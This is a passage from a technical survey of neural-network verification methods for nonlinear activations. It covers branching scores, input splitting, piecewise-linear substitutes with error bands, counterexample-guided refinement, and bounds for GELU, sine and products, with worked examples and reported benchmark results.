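| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
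| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the gain came from choosing better neurons. Over all 12 networks, basic branching raised the number of properties proved from 271 to 361 out of 1,200, the new score raised it to 531, and the chosen cuts added another 27. On the sigmoid networks, branching with the old score proved only 12 more properties out of 400, while the new score proved 67 more.

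GELU is the exception. Basic branching already did well on GELU networks, probably because GELU is close to ReLU except near zero, and on the largest one the new score alone proved three fewer properties than the old one. On a ReLU network the two scores performed almost equally, with BBPS proving 46.0 per cent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 properties and BaBSR 45.6 per cent. Both reached 46.2 per cent with a common add-on that uses the intercept of the ReLU's upper line instead when the main score is tiny. No such add-on exists yet for nonlinear functions in general.

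The gains from branching shrink as the networks grow. On the sigmoid networks with four layers, full branching verified 30 more properties at 100 neurons per layer but only 8 more at 500. A wider network takes longer to bound, so the verifier processes fewer subproblems in 300 seconds, and each split presumably removes a smaller share of the total error. A larger radius can also shrink the gains. At a radius of 8/255, branching raised the number of verified properties from 16 to 37 on a 4×100 sigmoid network, but only from 34 to 35 on the GELU network of that size.

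The filtering makes branching look more powerful than it would on ordinary test images. Plain CROWN scores zero on every network in this test because Shi and colleagues removed everything it could prove. In the first row, branching more than doubles the count, from 28 to 58. If CROWN had certified 200 images before they collected the 100 for that row, including those 200 would make the rise 228 to 258, a gain of 13 per cent. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, Shi and colleagues used the first 100 test images without this filter, and branching raised the total from 553 to 585. Those networks had no robustness training, so the filter doesn't explain the whole contrast. The filter is still sensible for comparing branching scores with one another, since easy images would only add the same number to every column. The highest possible score may be below 100, because some of the remaining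 properties may be false even though the attack found no counterexample.

Removing the refuted images also means that the order in which the verifier examines open subproblems can make little difference. If a property is true, the verifier has to settle every subproblem whatever the order, but if it is false, one counterexample ends the search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, gave priority to the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speed-ups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, and their method helped most on false properties.

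### Scores based on a neuron's error

VeriNet used a simpler score for sigmoid and tanh in 2020. For each relaxed neuron, Henriksen records an error, the largest vertical distance between its two lines, and carries it forward through the weights. The result is a number E for each neuron and class, which estimates how far that neuron's relaxation can move the class's score. Let c be the correct class and T the set of wrong classes that the verifier hasn't yet ruled out. A neuron's impact is

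|T| · |min(E_c, 0)| + the sum of max(E_t, 0) over all t in T.

Negative errors reduce the lower bound on the correct class, and positive errors raise the upper bounds on the rival classes. The factor |T| is the number of remaining rival classes, included because raising the lower bound on the correct class helps rule out all of them.

This works for any activation that has two bounding lines, but it in effect assumes that a split removes the neuron's whole error, which is true for ReLU but not for a sigmoid. In the running example, VeriNet's least-area lines are 0.0546 apart for both neurons, so the first neuron's impact on h is 7 × 0.0546, or 0.38, and the second's is 0.055. With those lines the bound on h is −0.075, and the first neuron is the main cause. But splitting it at 0 raises the bound on the left half only to −0.021, about a seventh of the improvement predicted by the score. Other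 branching methods for sigmoid and tanh also combine the looseness of a neuron's lines with its influence on the output.

In 2021, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* added an indirect effect to the score. Splitting a neuron narrows the intervals of later neurons, which tightens their lines too. To estimate this effect, the method compares the error that a neuron passes on with the distance between zero and the later neuron's limit, since a ReLU's error vanishes when that limit reaches zero. The formula doesn't apply to a sigmoid, whose error shrinks gradually as its interval narrows, with no such threshold. A version for curved activations would have to estimate how much the error shrinks.

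### Splitting the input

Instead of splitting neurons, the verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. This works for any activation without a special rule, because each box is the same verification problem over a smaller region. It tightens the bounding lines in every layer and, unlike a combination of neuron splits, never creates a case that contains no inputs.

The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. In the running example, both sides have length 2, so this rule results in a tie. Halving the range of x₁ leaves z₂ between −2 and 1 in the half that contains the minimum, and the bound stays at 0.307. Halving the range of x₂ leaves z₂ between −1 and 2 in that half, and the bound rises to 0.330, which is enough to prove h > 0.32. A better rule, BaBSB from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, would select x₂ here. It computes a quick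 bound for both halves of every input dimension and picks the dimension whose worse half has the highest bound.

Both rules suit problems with few inputs. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box gives 32 boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving each range once would give a 925-digit number of boxes. Halving only one pixel's range takes little computation but barely changes the bound, and BaBSB needs more computation as the number of dimensions grows. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits for this reason.

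Control problems are often small enough for input splitting, because a controller may read only a few quantities, such as position, speed and angle, even if its network has hundreds of neurons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify a controller together with the system it steers, over several time steps. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split the controller's neurons and also the system's state at any step. The state at a later step isn't an input to the whole problem, but it has just as few coordinates, and splitting one tightens the bounds on every part of the dynamics that depends on it.

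### Cutting at an angle

Boxes with sides parallel to the axes can't express a relation between inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show the problem with a ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers,

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

for x and y between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1. After n halvings of x, the piece next to x = 1 has an upper bound of

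1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1),

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Halving y as well doesn't help. Part of the difficulty is that the property has no slack. For the weaker claim that the output is at most 1.01, seven halvings would be enough on this piece.

One cut along the diagonal x = y settles the original property. Where y ≥ x, the second ReLU passes y − x through unchanged, so the output is y. Where y ≤ x, that ReLU outputs zero, so the output is x.

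Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts automatically. It picks an unstable neuron and takes the linear functions of the input that bound the neuron's z from below and above. It then forms up to three regions: one where the lower function is at least 0, so the neuron is active; one where the upper function is at most 0, so the neuron is inactive; and one where neither holds. It rotates the coordinates so that the cut runs parallel to an axis, and a linear-programming solver finds the new limits. The linear programs stay small because they contain only the input variables. The chosen neuron may still be unstable in the third region, and Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the procedure ends.

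On ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, DCut needed fewer subproblems in 94 per cent of cases than ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input at a time. In one case, it proved the property with 64 verified subproblems instead of 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 12 per cent of cases, because its solver calls took longer than the extra splits they avoided.

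On a sigmoid network, a tilted cut would lose its main guarantee, because the neuron stays curved on both sides of the cut. DCut can also stop cutting once a region contains no unstable ReLUs, but a sigmoid network has no equivalent stopping point. A tilted cut could still relate inputs to one another. In the running example, a cut along x₁ = x₂ does the same as cutting the second neuron at 0, so with tuned lines it gives the exact minimum, while the best halving of a single input gives 0.330.

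## Replacing the curve with piecewise-linear segments

Every method so far keeps the sigmoid in the network and fits new lines to it during the search. A verifier can instead replace the curve with connected straight segments before the search begins. The new activation bends only at known points, so splitting a neuron's input range at those points makes the neuron exactly linear on each piece, as splitting at zero does for ReLU. Verifiers and integer-programming solvers built for ReLU can then run a complete search on the new network. Their result applies to the original network only if the method accounts for the error that the replacement introduces.

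### Why the substitute needs an error band

The property that σ(x) − 0.15x < 0.59 for all x between −2 and 2 is false, because the left-hand side reaches 0.593 at x = 1.491. Replacing the sigmoid with its chord over this interval, 0.5 + 0.190x, lowers the maximum of the left-hand side to 0.581. Even a solver that makes no errors about the chord would therefore report the false property as proved.

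To prevent this, the verifier needs a number e that limits how far the substitute ψ strays from the curve over the whole pre-activation interval. It then writes the neuron's output as

ψ(z) + ε, with −e ≤ ε ≤ e,

and lets the solver choose ε freely. The true output is always among the values that the solver considers, so a proof also holds for the real network. For the chord, e is 0.041, which raises the upper bound from 0.581 to 0.622, and the false proof disappears. Three segments with bends at −1.1 and 1.1 reduce e to 0.009 and give a bound of 0.595, close to the true maximum.

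The verifier can also use two separate piecewise-linear functions, one below the curve and one above, instead of a band of constant width. These functions can touch the curve where precision matters most, whereas the band leaves a margin of e even where ψ is exact.

### Passing segments to a ReLU solver

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove that any continuous chain of segments is a weighted sum of ReLUs. Let the bends be at p₁ < p₂ < …, let y₁ be the height at p₁, and let m₀, m₁, m₂, … be the slopes from left to right. Then

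ψ(z) = y₁ − m₀·ReLU(p₁ − z) + m₁·ReLU(z − p₁) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(z − p₂) + …

Each later term switches on at its own bend and changes the slope by its coefficient. The three-segment sigmoid above becomes

0.250 − 0.145·ReLU(−1.1 − z) + 0.228·ReLU(z + 1.1) − 0.082·ReLU(z − 1.1).

An integer-programming solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. It can represent t = ReLU(z) with one such variable s. For limits l < 0 < u, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the standard inequalities:

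- t ≥ 0 and t ≥ z
- t ≤ u·s
- t ≤ z − l(1 − s)

Setting s = 1 forces t = z, and setting s = 0 forces t = 0. If the solver temporarily allows s to be a fraction, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle around an unstable ReLU. An older variant uses the larger of |l| and u in place of both, which is still correct but gives a looser region when |l| and u differ.

Schwartz and colleagues' appendix gives the inequalities for ReLU(z), but their formula uses ReLU(z − pⱼ), so a program must shift both the variable and its limits. If it shifts only the variable, the old limits can exclude values that the neuron takes, making the proof unsound.

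More segments narrow the band but multiply the cases, as repeated cuts do. An image generator for MNIST has 784 sigmoids in its output layer, one per pixel. Three segments on each give 3^784 combinations, a number with 375 digits. A solver never visits most of these combinations, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed NeWise, rejected piecewise-linear bounds in 2022 because they would "drastically reduce the verification scalability".

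### Adding segments only where a counterexample needs them

Most neurons don't need extra segments to prove a given property. Wu and colleagues therefore start with a coarse enclosure and use its failures to decide where to refine it. This is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, an established technique for checking hardware and software. Pulina and Tacchella's program from 2010 also reacted to spurious counterexamples, but it shrank the boxes on every neuron at once. The newer loop refines individual neurons:

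1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines, using the DeepPoly or CROWN rules, and leave the ReLUs exact.
2. Ask a ReLU verifier, in this case Marabou, for a violation. If none exists, the property holds.
3. Otherwise Marabou returns a value for every variable in the network. At each sigmoid, compare the returned output q with σ(p), where p is the returned input. If they agree everywhere, the real network computes the same values and the violation is real.
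4. Where they disagree, add a bound that passes through the true point (p, σ(p)) and excludes (p, q). Return to step 2.

The new bound consists of two segments that meet at p:

g(z) = σ(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p

g(z) = σ(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p

(Wu and colleagues call this function h.) The verifier requires the neuron's output to be at most g(z) if q was above the curve, and at least g(z) if q was below it.

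The network h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) needs only one round. Both neurons have the interval [−2, 2], and the aim is to prove h > 0.32. With DeepPoly's lines, the relaxed network has a minimum of 0.164, at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The first neuron has the correct output there, 0.119 at z₁ = −2. The second has an output of 0.671 at z₂ = 0, where σ is 0.5, so only the second neuron needs a new bound. The new bound passes through (0, 0.5) and consists of the chord from −2 to 0, with slope 0.190, and the tangent at 0, with slope 0.25, to the right of zero. The next call to the solver gives the exact minimum, 0.334, which proves the property.

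The upper bound gets steeper at zero, so the region below it isn't convex and the solver has to treat the two sides as separate cases. This effectively cuts the second neuron at 0, which GenBaB's area-based table would not have led to. The neuron and the cutting point both came from the counterexample, so they depend on the property being verified.

### Choosing the two slopes

The slopes must keep g on the correct side of the curve. The table gives Wu and colleagues' choices for a spurious point below the curve, where g is a lower bound. Rotating by 180° gives the choices for a point above the curve.

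| Position | Slope β, to the left of p | Slope γ, to the right of p |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | tangent at p | tangent at p |
| l < p < 0 < u | tangent at p | no steeper than the curve anywhere from p to u |
| p = 0 | tangent at 0 | chord from 0 to u |
| l < 0 < p < u | steep enough to pass below the convex part | chord from p to u |
| l ≥ 0 | chord from l to p | chord from p to u |

On an interval where the curve is entirely convex, the two slopes are equal and g is an ordinary tangent, so the solver has no extra case to handle. The soundness proof for the fourth row compares the left segment with a line that starts at the curve's left endpoint and has the smaller of the two end slopes. The segment must be below that line wherever z is negative.

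Wu and colleagues note that two entries, γ in the second row and β in the fourth, aren't the tightest possible, and suggest a search to improve them. The best γ can be found without a search. As the right end of a chord starting at p, on the convex side, moves right, the chord's slope first rises and then may fall, so it is smallest at one of the two extremes. The best γ is therefore the smaller of σ′(p) and the slope of the chord from p to u. On [−2, 2] with p = −1, these are 0.197 and 0.204, so γ can be 0.197, while the rule in the table allows at most 0.105. The better value also equals β, so the bend disappears and the solver has one case fewer to consider.

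The two-segment bound can also be written as a leaky ReLU, an activation that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Verifiers that support leaky ReLUs could then run on the refined problem. Wu and colleagues describe this encoding but don't use it.

### How many bounds to add, and whether the loop ends

One new bound is enough to exclude a counterexample, but adding one per round could take many rounds. Adding a bound at every mismatched sigmoid would again create too many cases. Wu and colleagues allow at most m new bounds in the first round and multiply the limit by k after each round. With their values, m = 30 and k = 2, the limits are 30, 60, 120 and so on.

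They compared six settings on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 problems, and the program solved all 20 only with m = 30 and k = 2. With m = 50 and k = 1.5, it solved only seven of the MNIST problems, but it took an average of 40 seconds instead of 121. That average covers only solved problems, so the setting looks faster partly because the program failed on the hard ones.

Two theorems establish that the loop is sound and that each refinement keeps the enclosure sound and excludes the current spurious counterexample. Neither guarantees that the loop ends. A new bound touches the curve only at p, so the next spurious point may be close by.

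Suppose the loop has to prove a property with no slack, for example that σ(x) − 0.15x never exceeds its exact maximum, reached at about x = 1.491. Any bound through another point of the curve leaves a small gap at this x, so the relaxed maximum stays slightly too high. The loop can finish only if one of its points is exactly where the true maximum occurs.

### Results on image generators

Wu and colleagues tested the loop on classifiers with an image generator in front, a set-up they built for changes such as fog. The generator takes an image and eight numbers that control the change. The verifier must show that the label stays the same for all values of these numbers within a radius δ of zero. Because δ limits the generator's controls rather than pixel values, results from different generators aren't directly comparable.

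The experiments increased δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran for 20 minutes. The table gives the average certified δ over 100 MNIST images, using a generator trained to shear the digits. "Fixed lines" means each sigmoid keeps its first two lines throughout.

| Hidden neurons (generator; classifier) | Fixed lines, no search | Fixed lines, exact ReLUs | Two segments on every sigmoid | Refinement |
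|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200; 32 + 32 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| 400; 32 + 32 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 200; 64 + 32 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| 400; 64 + 32 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.121 |
| 200; 128 + 64 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.146 |
| 400; 128 + 64 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.122 |

In five of the six rows, using segments for every sigmoid was worse than keeping the original lines. Using three segments instead of two helped in only one row. The finer enclosure is more precise in principle, but the solver has less time for each case.

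Refinement gave the largest δ in every row, and also on all four pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, which Wu and colleagues tested with fog. On those pairs, the average δ ranged from 0.172 to 0.287 with refinement, compared with 0.154 to 0.273 for fixed lines with exact ReLUs. But most of the improvement over plain bound propagation came from splitting the ReLUs, which increased δ by 25 to 41 per cent across all ten pairs. Refining the sigmoids added another 5 to 13 per cent. The average gain from refinement was always smaller than one step of 0.02, so refinement must have made no difference on many images.

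Refinement also took longer than fixed lines with exact ReLUs. At the largest certified δ, the average proof time was 84 to 192 seconds on MNIST, compared with 8 to 76, and 58 to 141 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 to 34. Part of the increase is due to the larger δ, which makes the problem harder. The loop needed few rounds, averaging about one on MNIST and two to five on CIFAR-10.

The method reveals more about a classifier than accuracy does. On MNIST with shear, two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0 per cent of the tested images for the first and 73.8 per cent for the second. The true difference could be smaller, since the verifier may have left some images uncertified only because it ran out of time. The certificates cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include every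 kind of real fog.

### Starting from a tighter relaxation

The refinement loop can start from any sound enclosure. Wu and colleagues also started it from PRIMA's joint constraints on groups of neurons. They tested MNIST networks with sigmoid activations on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Network | PRIMA | With refinement | Average time, PRIMA | Average time, with refinement |
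|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 107 s | 120 s |
| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 198 s | 261 s |
| Small convolutional | 56 | 63 | 101 s | 158 s |

The table omits a fourth network, 9×100, because Shi and colleagues dispute its result. The gain on 6×200 depends on which baseline is right. Wu and colleagues got 65 images when they ran PRIMA, but Shi and colleagues report a figure of 73 from PRIMA's developers, which would reduce the gain from refinement from ten images to two. On 6×100, the two PRIMA figures are 52 and 53, so the gain there is more certain.

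A further test used 35 sigmoid problems from VNN-COMP 2021. The competition version of α,β-CROWN solved 29, and PRIMA with refinement solved one of the remaining six. α,β-CROWN could not yet refine a sigmoid, so it stopped when its first set of bounds was inconclusive and never used its full five minutes on these problems.

### Sharing a budget of segments across neurons

Refinement places segments during the search, separately for each property, whereas Schwartz and colleagues place them once per network, before any property is known. They developed the method for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which every unit has its own curve, learned during training. These curves can rise and fall several times, so the tangent rules for S-shaped functions don't apply, and a lookup table for standard activations doesn't cover them.

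The program first works out how much each extra segment would reduce the error. For each unit, it samples the curve on a fine grid and uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a problem from the best solutions to smaller ones. It tries every possible endpoint for the first segment, combines each with the best way to cover the rest of the curve, and keeps the choice with the smallest maximum error. One run gives the error e for every number of segments up to a limit.

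Approximating a sigmoid on [−2, 2] with one segment gives an error of 0.041. Using two segments doesn't reduce the error, because the best place to join them is at 0, where the single segment already meets the curve. Three segments reduce the error to 0.009.

The second step estimates how much each unit's error matters. Suppose the substitute network feeds a unit the input ẑ instead of z. If Λ is the curve's greatest slope in absolute value, then

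|σ(z) − ψ(ẑ)| ≤ e + Λ|z − ẑ|.

The first term is the unit's own error, and the second is the error it inherits from earlier layers. Applying this layer by layer gives their Theorem 1, which bounds the output error by

S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + Sₙeₙ,

where the sum covers all units. Each weight S comes from the absolute weights and greatest slopes along all paths from that unit to the output. The bound is usually loose, because it assumes that every curve is at its steepest and that no errors cancel. But to share out the segments, the program only needs the relative sizes of the S's to be about right.

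The remaining step is to choose how many segments each neuron gets, keeping the total within a limit and the weighted sum as small as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but manageable here because the segment counts are small whole numbers. In the example h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the weights are 7 and 1. Splitting four segments evenly gives an error bound of 0.33, while giving three to the first neuron and one to the second reduces it to 0.11.

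In this case, though, the band loosens the bound more than the better allocation tightens it. The lower bound on h becomes 0.334 − 0.106, or 0.228, which is worse than the 0.307 from a single well-chosen pair of lines. Both neurons' segments meet the curve exactly where h is smallest, but the solver still subtracts the full error for each neuron. Allocating segments by the error bound also places them on the first neuron, whereas the refinement loop needed only one bend in the second.

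### Results on learned activations

Schwartz and colleagues compared their allocation with one that gives every unit the same number of segments, keeping the total number of segments the same. They measured the width of the proven output range, so narrower is better. These results are for five of the 13 networks, with an average of five segments per unit and every input within 0.01 of zero.

| What the network learned | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Equal segments | Optimised segments |
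|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 20 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Product of two numbers | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Knee angle from prosthetic sensors | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

Optimised allocation gave a narrower range than equal allocation on 10 of the 13 networks, tied on one and gave a wider range on two. On those two networks, its range was also wider than that of interval arithmetic, although the abstract calls the improvement consistent.

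The ranges are also very wide for such small input regions. The product of two numbers that are each within 0.01 of zero varies by only 0.0002, yet the proven range for the network trained to compute it is 0.964 wide. Making the input region ten times larger widens the range only to 1.031, so most of the width seems to come from the error bands rather than the inputs. The program builds its segments for each unit's full range, so a query about a tiny region still has to include the worst error anywhere in that full range.

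The results also have a small gap in soundness. The dynamic program measures errors only at 1,000 grid points per curve, so the ranges aren't strictly proven without a correction for the error between points. Schwartz and colleagues derive this correction but left it out of the experiments because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand. It would be at most about 0.002 for a sigmoid on [−2, 2], but could be larger for a learned curve with steep sections.

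Solving times were similar for both allocations, as expected with equal numbers of 0–1 variables. Computing the segments took longer than verification on the smallest networks but added little to the total time on the largest. The same segments can be reused for any number of queries. Verifying a fourteenth network, with 53,000 parameters, exceeded the 1,000-second limit at almost every setting. All the tests used KANs, so they don't show how the method would compare with tuned lines on an ordinary sigmoid network.

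### Activations that are already piecewise linear

Some networks use activations that are already piecewise linear. *Hard tanh* equals z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. *Hard sigmoid* is 0 up to some point, then rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. A common version equals z/6 + 1/2 between z = −3 and z = 3. A verifier needs no error band for either function, because the segments match it exactly.

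A proof about a hard-sigmoid network doesn't apply to the corresponding sigmoid network. If both sigmoids in the running example are replaced with hard sigmoids, both neurons stay on the sloping piece and the minimum of h is 0.667, twice the true value of 0.334. The two functions differ by up to 0.069, so a verifier that replaced the sigmoid with the hard sigmoid would have to include that difference as an error band.

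*Extending Neural Network Verification* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) handles these functions exactly with *star sets*. A star describes a set of points as a centre plus a linear combination of fixed vectors, whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. Applying a layer's weights to a star changes only the centre and the vectors, and cutting the star at a given value of one neuron only adds an inequality.

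For a hard-tanh neuron, the program cuts the star at −1 and 1. It leaves the middle part unchanged and sets the neuron's value to −1 in the lower part and to 1 in the upper part. Hard sigmoid works the same way, except that the program rescales the middle part. The program discards empty parts. The remaining stars together contain exactly the values the network can produce, so the method finds real violations as well as proofs. But each neuron can triple the number of stars. To avoid this, the program can enclose the activation in a triangle or trapezoid and keep a single star, but the method is then no longer complete.

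Antal and colleagues tested both versions on a network that classifies sonar signals as coming from rocks or metal cylinders. It has 60 inputs, 60 ReLUs and a hard sigmoid at the output, and a step function then gives the label. At a radius of 0.01 around four inputs, the exact version proved two cases robust and the other two not robust, taking from 4 to 206 seconds. The single-star version proved one case robust and was inconclusive on the other three, one of which was robust.

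This network has only one hard-sigmoid neuron, so its results don't show how quickly three-way splits increase the number of parts. The same program's results on ReLU networks for hovering drones give some idea, although each split there creates only two parts. Of 16 problems, the exact version proved nine, refuted three and reached its 48-hour limit on four. The single-star version took at most about a minute and a half per problem but proved none.

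## Sine, GELU, products and attention

The rules for sigmoid and tanh rely on three properties: the curve never falls, it has one inflection point, and it has one input. GELU and sine lack the first two, and a product has more than one input. Applying a sigmoid rule to such a function can make a verifier unsound. On [−2, 2], DeepPoly's lower line passes through the left end of the curve with the smaller of the two end slopes. For GELU that slope is −0.085, so at z = −0.75 the line is at −0.152, which is above the curve's value of −0.170, and the line is not a valid lower bound.

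Shi and colleagues derived bounds for GELU, sine and products because α,β-CROWN could not previously adjust its linear bounds for any of them. Each new bound has one adjustable number and is sound for every permitted value of that number.

### GELU

GELU is convex between its inflection points at −√2 and √2 and concave outside them. An interval on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so the verifier can adjust the tangent point there much as it does for a sigmoid, except that the curvature changes sign at √2 or −√2 instead of at zero. Because the method depends on curvature, it still works where GELU dips below zero.

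If l < 0 < u, the chord is always a valid upper line, even when the interval contains both inflection points. The chord's slope is between 0 and 1, while GELU falls to the left of −0.75 and rises with a slope above 1 to the right of 0.75. The curve therefore drops below the chord as x moves inwards from either end. Between −0.75 and 0.75 the curve is convex, so it can't rise back above the chord.

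The lower line is a tangent at some point d in the convex part of the curve. Any d is valid between the point whose tangent passes through the left end of the curve and the point whose tangent passes through the right end. The verifier finds each of these two points by binary search.

On [−2, 2] the chord is 0.5z + 0.955, and d can range from about −1.18 to 1.18, which gives slopes from −0.12 to 1.12. A ReLU on the same interval has the chord 0.5z + 1 and lower lines with slopes from 0 to 1, so the two relaxations are very similar.

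### Sine

For each bound on a sine, the verifier first tries the chord and keeps it if it is valid. Otherwise, it uses the S-shaped method if the interval contains no turning point and at most one inflection point. The remaining intervals can contain several peaks and troughs, and checking a tangent against each would be tedious.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by looking only at the ends. Take the lower line on [0, 12], an interval with troughs at 4.712 and 10.996. The method has two halves:

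1. Subtract a multiple of 2π from the left endpoint so that it falls between −π/2 and 3π/2. Here 0 is already in that range. A binary search finds the tangent that passes through the curve at this endpoint and touches it again before the trough at 3π/2. The point of contact is 4.493, and the slope is −0.217. Any point of contact from there to 3π/2 is valid.
2. Subtract a multiple of 2π from the right endpoint so that it falls between 3π/2 and 7π/2. This moves 12 to 5.717. The curve is already convex there, so the limit is the tangent at the endpoint itself, and any point from 3π/2 to 5.717 is valid.

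The lines in the first half slope downwards. After the trough, such a line is below −1, so no later part of the sine can reach it. The lines in the second half slope upwards, and the same argument works from right to left.

A single parameter running from 4.493 to 5.717 covers both halves. When it passes 3π/2, the actual point of contact jumps from the first trough to the last, but the line changes continuously, because at 3π/2 it is the horizontal line at −1, which touches both troughs. Gradient steps can therefore cross from one half to the other. The upper line works the same way, with peaks in place of troughs.

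### Products

An LSTM multiplies the output of a gate by a stored value, and transformers multiply in every attention layer. The graph of xy is a saddle, so a verifier has to enclose it between planes. Suppose that l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′. Then (x − l)(y − l′) and (u − x)(u′ − y) can't be negative, and multiplying them out gives two lower planes:

xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′

xy ≥ u′x + uy − uu′

In the same way, (x − l)(u′ − y) and (u − x)(y − l′) give two upper planes:

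xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′

xy ≤ l′x + uy − ul′

Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane. Shi and colleagues therefore use α times the first plus (1 − α) times the second, with α between 0 and 1, and combine the two upper planes in the same way with a separate α.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, y lies between 1 and 3, and the property to verify is xy − 2x − y + 4 > 0. The left-hand side equals (x − 1)(y − 2) + 2, so its true minimum is 1. The two lower planes for xy are x and 3x + 2y − 6.

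| Lower plane for xy | What remains after substitution | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| First (α = 1) | 4 − x − y | −1 |
| Second (α = 0) | x + y − 2 | −1 |
| Halfway (α = 1/2) | 1 | 1 |

Neither plane proves the property, but their average gives the exact minimum.

An area rule couldn't have found this, because every value of α gives the same volume. The volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre of the box, where both lower planes and all their averages have the same height. The choice of α therefore has to depend on the property being verified.

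*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same planes differently. The maximum of two lower planes P and Q is a tighter bound than either, but it is not itself a plane. It equals P + ReLU(Q − P), and replacing this ReLU with its usual linear lower bound, α(Q − P), gives the weighted average again. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, chooses α either by a rule or by gradient steps.

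The rule, which Zhang and colleagues used for ReLU, sets α to 0 or 1 according to which of the two limits on Q − P is further from zero. As printed, it can't determine α for a product, because Q − P always runs from −w to w over the box, where w is the width of x's interval times the width of y's, so the two limits always tie. The rule-based version still gave different results from the baseline, presumably because the program computes the limits some other way or breaks ties in favour of the other plane.

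The experiments covered ten transformers that classify the sentiment of reviews, with 140 problems each. The baseline always uses the same one of the two planes. With one layer, the tuned version certified about the same radius as the baseline on one of the two datasets and a slightly larger radius on the other. With six layers, it certified up to 3.6 times the baseline's radius. Finding the largest certifiable radius on one six-layer model took 974 seconds with the tuned version and 11 with the baseline. Across all models, the tuned version took between 33 and 97 times as long.

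In one problem, the tuned radius was smaller than the baseline's, which can happen because the search starts from random values of α. Starting from the baseline's plane and keeping the best result would prevent this. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that each of their balls surrounds a word's *embedding*, the vector that represents it, and may contain the embeddings of few other real words.

### Splitting a value that feeds several functions

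In a plain network, each pre-activation goes into one activation function. An LSTM's stored value goes into two nonlinear functions, a tanh and a product with the next time step's forget gate, which controls how much of the value the network keeps. GenBaB therefore splits the interval of a value in the computation, rather than a single nonlinear function, and refits the bounds of every function that receives that value. Its branching score adds up the effects of the split through all of these functions.

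Suppose the stored value lies between −2 and 2 and the gate between 0 and 1. Splitting the stored value's range at 0 reduces the area between the least-area lines for tanh from 1.59 to 1.12, and the volume between the planes for the product from 8 to 4. A score based only on the tanh would leave out the reduction in volume.

With a product, the verifier can also choose which of the two factors to split. Cutting either factor's interval in half halves the volume. A cut that leaves a fraction t of the interval on one side reduces the total volume to t² + (1 − t)² of the original, which is smallest at t = 1/2. GenBaB's lookup table would therefore store the midpoint for a product on its own. The table can improve on the midpoint only when the factor being split also feeds a curved function.

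### Lines for any activation

SiLU, also known as Swish, is z·σ(z), and its graph looks like GELU's. According to Kern and colleagues, Swish and its variants appear in the LLaMA language models and in several object detectors. Before anyone had worked out bounding lines for SiLU itself, auto_LiRPA could bound it in two steps, by fitting lines to σ(z) and then planes to the product of z and σ(z). Both steps are sound, but the second treats z and σ(z) as independent, so it allows for a large z together with a small σ(z).

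Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, show how much this loses on the interval [−1.5, 5.5]. The two-step method gives

−0.15z − 0.495 ≤ z·σ(z) ≤ 0.825z + 0.96.

The upper line is almost exactly the chord, which is the best possible upper line. The lower line is far too low. At the midpoint, z = 2, it is at −0.80, while the function is at 1.76 and the best valid lower line reaches 1.756.

LinSyn treats the activation as a whole and needs only its definition. To find an upper line, it takes three steps:

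1. It evaluates the function at evenly spaced points and solves a linear program for the line with the least area under it that is no lower than the function at any of them.
2. The line may still cut through the curve between the points. A local optimiser looks for the place where the curve rises furthest above the line, and LinSyn moves the line up by that amount plus a tiny margin.
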